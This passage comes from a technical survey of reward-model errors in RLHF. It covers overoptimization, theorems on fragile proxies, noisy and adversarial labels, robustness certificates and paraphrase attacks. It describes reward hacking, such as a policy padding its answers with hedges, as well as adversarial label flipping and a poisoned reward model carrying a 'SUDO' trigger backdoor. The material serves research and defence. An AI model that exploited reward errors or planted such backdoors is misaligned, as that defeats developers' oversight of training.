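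Some errors in the reward even help training. In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training concentrates on it and stalls. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets −1, training reaches the best answer without stalling. Inflating a bad answer's reward is harmful, because training can stall on that answer even when its reward isn't the highest.

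Reward-model accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, so it is a poor guide to the trained policy. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. They tried a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answers score below the policy's average. This modified accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

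### Optimization favours overestimated answers

An answer can have the highest score because it is good or because its reward is too high. Suppose a policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, and true quality and reward error vary independently between answers, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score is 4.6 above the mean, with 2.3 coming from true quality and 2.3 from reward error. Optimization still helps, since the gain in true quality is about 70% of what a perfect reward would achieve.

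The outcome can be much worse if the error is concentrated on one rare answer. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer once in a million times, and its inferred reward is 2 while all other answers have 0. The KL formula then gives:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{2/\beta}$ | Probability of the bad answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.15 | 617,000 | 38% |
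| 0.1 | 485 million | 99.8% |

An answer with probability $p$ under the reference policy dominates the optimised policy once its excess reward passes about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 1.4 for a one-in-a-million answer and 2.8 for a one-in-a-trillion answer. An error in the answer's reward contributes to the average error on the reference policy's answers in proportion to $p$, so as $p$ falls, this contribution shrinks much faster than the threshold grows.

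### Low average error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about this contrast. Regret measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1. The paper calls a data distribution safe, for given tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $L$, if every inferred reward with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below $L$. Errors are measured as fractions of the reward's range.

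The first, positive result is that a distribution that gives every answer some probability is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, an answer whose true reward is $L$ below the best can come first only if the errors on those two answers add up to at least $L$. The average error is then at least $L\,p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any answer, so any smaller average error is safe. But with a million equally likely answers and $L = 0.1$, the average error must stay below $10^{-7}$.

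The negative results fix $\varepsilon$ in advance. Suppose a policy with regret of at least $L$ uses only answers that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward could then give those answers the top score, be correct everywhere else, and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$, so the data distribution is unsafe. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ such bad policies with no answers in common, no distribution can cover them all, so every distribution is unsafe. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. One style the paper gives as an example replaces every space in a harmful answer with a cat emoji.

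A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The theorem for RLHF assumes that the reference policy gives every answer some probability, and that for every prompt at least one answer is bad enough and improbable enough. Under these assumptions, some reward predicts the annotators' choices with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, but the best KL-penalized policy for that reward has a regret of at least $L$. How improbable the bad answer must be depends on $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ and $L$. An answer with probability $p$ appears in only about $2p$ of the comparisons, or about twice in a million comparisons if $p$ is one in a million, so its reward can rise past $\beta\log(1/p)$ with almost no effect on the average prediction error.

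These are worst-case theorems, so one bad reward is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no training run would ever produce that reward. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often such failures happen in practice.

### What coverage can guarantee

Positive guarantees rely on limiting how far the new policy can move beyond the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a bound on the loss of true reward that is proportional to $C$ times the root mean squared reward error on the reference policy's answers, where $C$ caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of any answer to the reference policy's. If all inferred rewards lie between −1 and 1, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ that limit is 20, which allows the new policy to concentrate on an answer that the reference policy gives once in 485 million samples.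 $C$ can then be so large that the bound, though correct, is nearly useless.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to replace the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence. Moving all probability to an answer with starting probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ but a $\chi^2$ divergence of $1/p - 1$. For the one-in-a-million answer, these are about 14 and about a million, before multiplying by the strength of the penalty.

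One can also restrict the shape of the reward. Zhao and colleagues define a coverage coefficient $D$ such that the difference between two candidate rewards at any single answer is at most $D$ times their root mean squared difference on the reference policy's answers. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $k$ features, a well-chosen reference policy makes $D^2$ roughly $k$, however many answers there are. Such a reward can't be very wrong on one answer without being wrong elsewhere. But the guarantee can be loose. With 2,000 features and a typical error of 0.01, the error at one answer could reach about 0.45, which at $\beta = 0.1$ allows probabilities to change by a factor of several thousand.

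### Fragile proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that optimizes a proxy, an imperfect copy of human values, as optimization becomes unlimited. The paper calls the proxy catastrophic if every optimizer eventually drives the true value to its minimum.

In their continuous model, the true value varies continuously over a box of possible states, and tests guarantee that the proxy is almost right almost everywhere. They prove that a catastrophic proxy still exists, however strict the tests, by constructing one with a thin spike at the worst state. One of their example optimizers gives each state a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}$, where $p$ is the starting distribution, $g$ the proxy and $k$ the optimizing power. This is the KL formula with $k = 1/\beta$, so unlimited optimization corresponds to removing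 the penalty.

With finitely many states and values from 0 to 1, having many states with a value of 1 offers partial protection against errors in the proxy. If no state has a value of 1, an error on a single state can be catastrophic, because the proxy can rank a bad state first by giving it a value of 1. If a tenth of the states have a value of 1, the proxy can rank a bad state strictly first only by overrating it and underrating all of that tenth, so it must be wrong on slightly more than a tenth of the states. However, overrating the bad state alone can still create a tie, and an optimizer could then choose the bad state.

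In a third model, which needs no spike, the proxy reward includes everything that people value but trades those things off at different exchange rates. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Comparisons can determine these exchange rates poorly, for example when thoroughness and length nearly always increase together. However, the theorem allows the exchange rates to be very wrong. If all rewards are within $\eta$ of the truth, the loss is at most $2\eta$, as with ties.

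Cross and colleagues note that their results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also say the spike construction is not particularly natural.

### Different rewards for equally good answers

Actual reward models make a more ordinary error, which Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when the question asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, because Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Even with $\beta = 1$, a gap of 18 multiplies the probability of answering Djokovic relative to Farah by 66 million.

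On questions with several correct answers, four reward models scored correct answers clearly above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave nearly equal scores to equally good answers in only 35% to 45% of pairs. The second measure counts all wrong answers as equally bad, which may make the models look more oversensitive than they are.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose rounding the rewards. Their method scores each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the spread to estimate the noise. It then groups answers whose rewards are hard to distinguish and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. For Skywork V1, the share of equally good pairs given nearly equal rewards rose from 42% to 53%, while the share of unequal pairs clearly ranked in the right order fell from 99% to 97%. For another model, the first share rose from 41% to 79%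 and the second fell from 97% to 83%.

One experiment on how oversensitivity affects behaviour used a dataset built so that 80% of comparisons rewarded following instructions. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred answer was the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained on the resulting reward got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Rounding the rewards reduced the hedging and preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions.

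They also compared raw and rounded rewards in 24 settings with real reward models. Rounding improved the results by more than one standard deviation in 10 settings and never made them significantly worse. But each setting had only three runs, and some results varied widely. In one setting, the average mathematics score fell from 52% to 33% with rounding because one run failed to answer the questions asked. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

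Rounding removes small errors within a group, but a tiny change near a boundary can move an answer to another group and change its reward by a whole unit.

### Optimization with noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find much milder effects from random label errors. Their theory treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the average gain in true reward is at most

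$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the highest of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit.

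Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. They repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gain still followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% without noise.

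This shows that the trend kept its shape, though the noise may still have done harm. Bradley–Terry noise also mainly flips preferences between answers with similar rewards, where errors matter least. Each gain is measured at whichever number of answers gave the highest true reward, so it leaves out any decline beyond that peak. A developer who can't observe the true reward would not know where to stop. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

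### Why the theorems look worse than the experiments

The results make different assumptions about what is wrong with the reward, what the data cover and how hard the policy optimizes.

| Result | Reward error | Coverage | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, RLHF theorem | Worst case with a low average | Every prompt has a bad, very rare answer | Exact optimum with a KL penalty |
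| Cross and colleagues, continuous model | Worst case, such as a thin spike | Tests may miss a tiny region | Unlimited |
| Shang and colleagues, bound for rare answers | Only on improbable answers | No assumption | Limited training time |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, hedging experiment | Consistent bias in 20% of comparisons | The bias is common in the data | Continued reinforcement learning |
| Aouad and colleagues, noisy labels | Independent label errors | New prompts, same source of answers | Best of at most 8,192, stopped at the peak |

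The one-in-a-million answer shows how a theorem can allow severe effects from a reward while an experiment with the same reward finds only mild ones. A sample of 8,192 answers has less than a 1% chance of including that answer, so picking the highest-reward answer in the sample will rarely reveal the error. The exact KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training lies somewhere between these extremes, and moves towards the second as it runs longer or uses a weaker penalty.

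The hedging experiment shows that a harmful error doesn't have to be rare. Independent label errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias gives the policy the same incentive on every prompt, and hedging words are easy to find. This fits the earlier label-flipping experiments, in which deliberately chosen flips did far more damage than random ones. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the danger to behaviour, since a bias in a fifth of the comparisons can spoil the policy even though a third of the labels can be wrong with little effect on the trend.

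## How can a claim that a reward model is robust be checked?

Whether a reward model is "robust to label noise" depends on what the speaker means. A claim that other people can check has to specify five things:

1. What changes, for example removed comparisons, flipped labels or different annotators.
2. How large the change is.
3. Whether the change is random or the most damaging one of that size.
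4. What has to stay the same: the parameters, the reward gaps, the ranking or the policy.
5. Whether the evidence is a proof that no such change matters, or a search that failed to find one that does.

A single successful attack refutes a claim of worst-case robustness, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Trying a few random changes is a particularly weak search.

### An audit of 300 comparisons

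Suppose annotators compare four answers. A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 55 to 45, and C beats D 90 to 10. The comparison graph is a chain, so the best fit reproduces all three win rates exactly, and the reward gap between two neighbours depends only on the hundred comparisons between them.

| Order | Gap | Standard error | Flips to reverse | Removals to reverse | Gap expected after 10% random flips |
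|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.41 | 0.20 | 11 | 21 | 0.32 |
| B above C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6 | 11 | 0.16 |
| C above D | 2.20 | 0.33 | 41 | 81 | 1.52 |

Flipping six chosen comparisons, 2% of the data, is enough to change the ranking. Five flips can at most bring B and C to a 50–50 tie, and the other neighbouring pairs need more, which proves that six is the minimum needed to reverse any pair. With larger datasets and looped graphs, an influence calculation usually gives only an upper limit on the number of flips needed.

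Random flips are much less harmful than flips chosen by an adversary. If each label has a 10% chance of flipping, about 30 labels change, but the expected order of the answers stays the same. B and C are reversed in about 7% of random draws. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs only 17 flips to reorder the top three answers as C, B, A.

B's lead over C is the easiest to reverse and the least certain statistically, at one standard error from zero. A's lead over B is two standard errors from zero, and C's lead over D is 6.6. Leads that are easier to reverse are less certain here because every pair has the same number of comparisons. As with leaderboards, collecting more comparisons with the same win rates would reduce the uncertainty but barely change the share of labels needed to reverse an order.

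The results differ if the claim is about gaps instead of order. The gap between C and D is the easiest to change, even though their order is the hardest to reverse. Flipping one of D's wins raises the C–D gap by 0.12, while flipping one of B's wins over A raises the A–B gap by only 0.04. Flipping all ten of D's wins makes the C–D gap infinite without changing the ranking.

A claim about the policy also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Suppose the policy starts uniform over the four answers. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives D only 2.7% of the time, so making the gap between C and D infinite moves 2.7% of the probability. Reversing A and B with 11 flips moves 11%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same 11 flips move 61%, because the policy had put almost all of its probability on A.

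These 300 records don't show who made each choice or which answer the annotator saw first, so no calculation on them can support a claim about new annotators or about position bias.

### What accuracy, resampling and retraining test

Held-out accuracy tests prediction on pairs similar to the training pairs, so it can miss large changes in the reward. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on them. With 10% of the labels reversed, a small model's accuracy on 8,552 test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it ordered 11.3% of the pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. About 6.1% of the pairs therefore went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy. Some of the changes may come from randomness in training rather than from the reversed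 labels.

The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels, 20% of the test pairs changed order. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps changed the order of 40% of the test pairs.

A fixed benchmark may also contain few of the answer pairs on which reward models differ. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models two at a time. For each two models, it took the ten pairs of answers on which they disagreed most and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs, although it does much better on the benchmark RewardBench 2. This suggests that when this model and another strongly disagree, this one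 is usually wrong. The figure does not estimate ordinary accuracy, because the test uses only pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the average over the ten models 50%.

Bootstrap intervals measure sampling variation. In the audit, resampling the comparisons would reverse B and C about 13% of the time, and A and B less than 2% of the time. But resampling individual votes treats them as independent. Suppose ten people had each supplied ten of the B–C votes, and any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.49, as in the earlier example with two groups of annotators. The standard error of the gap would then be 0.47 instead of 0.20. Resampling people would capture this correlation. Neither method searches for the worst change or can represent kinds of people who are missing from the data.

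Retraining a reward model with new random seeds tests how much its scores depend on randomness in the optimization. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. All of that variation could come from the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt, so a better test would compare the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

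Variation between seeds can exceed the error bars that developers usually report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models rather than reward models, the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 percentage points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large.

Training with several seeds is needed as a control, although agreement between seeds, like agreement within an ensemble, doesn't show what happens when a comparison changes. If a gap varies between runs with standard deviation $s$, the difference between the averages of $k$ runs on the original data and $k$ runs on the altered data has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. Detecting an effect of $s/2$ at two standard errors takes 32 runs on each dataset.

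### What a certificate covers

A certificate is stronger evidence than any of these tests, but it applies only to the kind of model its theorem covers, which in reward learning is often a weighted sum of fixed features. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) tested its poisoning certificate on a linear reward that was computed from the outputs of BERT, an older language model, and fitted to helpfulness scores rather than comparisons. Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear policy when they prove bounds for their defence against label flips, and their experiments with nonlinear policies are small and preliminary.

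Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, certify something else, the direction in which reinforcement learning pushes each answer. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the sign of an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Suppose the reward is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, where $h$ lists the features that the network computes for the answer and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(h-\bar h)$. The sign therefore can't flip as long as $\delta$ is shorter than

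$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{advantage}|}{\|h-\bar h\|}.$$

With an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2, this radius is 0.25. Ono and colleagues use it to give less weight to answers whose sign is easy to flip. This weighting improved the trained policy in most of their tests.

The formula is exact for the last layer, but it holds the features fixed, and retraining on different comparisons would change them. A version for all parameters needs a separate gradient for every answer, which Ono and colleagues found too computationally demanding for larger reward models. The radius is also a distance between weights, and converting it to a number of label flips requires the curvature of the likelihood. In the earlier example where thoroughness and length nearly always rose together, one flip could move the weights by up to 0.4 in the poorly determined direction under the bound, so a radius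 of 0.25 would not guarantee that the sign stays the same after even one flip. If every direction were as well determined as the best one, the same radius would guarantee the sign for about 60 flips.

### Reworded inputs

One can test robustness by changing the training data, which leads to a different reward function, or by keeping the reward function fixed and rewording the answers it scores. For a linear reward with weights $w$, and two answers whose features differ by $z$, a small change in the data changes the gap between their rewards by $\delta w^\top z$, while rewording changes it by $w^\top \delta z$. Either change can be large when the other is small. For instance, if unlimited data fixed the weight on length at exactly 1, losing a few comparisons would not change the reward, but padding an answer by one unit would still raise its score by 1.

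*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from 2026, measures this second kind of instability on 2,312 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. For each pair that a reward model ordered correctly, a program located the five places in each answer where the wording most affected the reward, and GPT-4o was told to rewrite those places without changing the meaning. The program repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the order reversed. A second test added a warning to the better answer, such as that it "may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one.

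| Reward model | Correct at first | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Deliberately poisoned 7B model | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The last two columns are shares of the pairs that the model first ordered correctly. They come from a targeted search, so ordinary rewording would presumably reverse fewer pairs. Beaver-7B was right barely more often than chance, and many of its correct orders may have been lucky guesses with small score gaps, which are easy to reverse. Adding a warning may also change the meaning of an answer.

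The poisoned model connects the two kinds of stability. Although 10% of its training examples were poisoned, it was the most accurate of the four models on unaltered pairs, and rewording changed its rankings least often. But inserting the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed 92.5% of the pairs it had ranked correctly. A developer who checked only accuracy and paraphrases would have picked this model.

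An earlier benchmark, *reWordBench* (2025), found that small changes of wording or format sometimes lowered the accuracy of leading reward models to well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved this loss of accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that judge robots' behaviour from images. It found that some were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was paraphrased, while others were consistently wrong across paraphrases.

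### Three published claims

The five elements make similar-sounding claims easier to compare. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls its reward model's performance "remarkably stable" under systematically shifted labels. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model until their own attack was "no longer successful". In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove that a limited number of poisoned comparisons cannot change the start of an answer.

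| | Noisy labels | Attack and retrain | Voting ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Training labels | The answers to be scored | Training comparisons, in any way |
| Size | Up to all labels | Any answer the attacker can find | Up to 9 comparisons |
| Random or worst case | Systematic shifts and random labels | Worst case | Worst case |
| What should stay the same | Average benchmark accuracy | The order of a good and a bad answer | The first words of the output |
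| Evidence | Trials | Failed search | Proof |

*Beyond Binary Preferences* trains on graded labels, which record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. Across all the shifts tested, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 75.7%, which means about 55% more errors than with the original labels. The claim concerns average accuracy, so it can hold even if many individual orders change, as they did in Wu's experiment. It also doesn't cover labels that an adversary chooses.

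Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They added about a thousand of these to the training data as losing answers, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. The attack stopped working after two rounds, but a failed attack can prove little. Against an ordinary reward model in a simulated setting, older attacks succeeded on 0% to 19% of test prompts, so a developer who had tried only those might have called the model robust. The new attack succeeded on every test prompt. However, it depends on the two reward models disagreeing, so it can miss bad answers that both overrate. Better evidence comes from policy training, where the retrained reward model allowed the policy to keep improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

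Ghitu and Wicker's proof relies on voting. They split HH-RLHF into 20 parts, train a language model on each with DPO, and let the 20 models vote on every token (a word or part of a word). One altered comparison can affect only one model, so it can reduce the leading token's margin by at most two votes. A margin of at least $2k+1$ votes is therefore safe against $k$ alterations. The largest possible margin is 20 votes, so the method can cover at most nine alterations.

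For the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, the strongest voting rule tested guarantees that the first 8.1 tokens on average stay unchanged if one comparison is altered, but only the first 0.8 if nine are. A weaker guarantee, which rules out only one specified harmful continuation, still covers 9.2 tokens against nine alterations. Both guarantees hold for any attack that makes up to the stated number of alterations. But they apply only to the ensemble, whose members each learn from a twentieth of the data, and not to an ordinary model trained on all the comparisons or to the reward that model implies.
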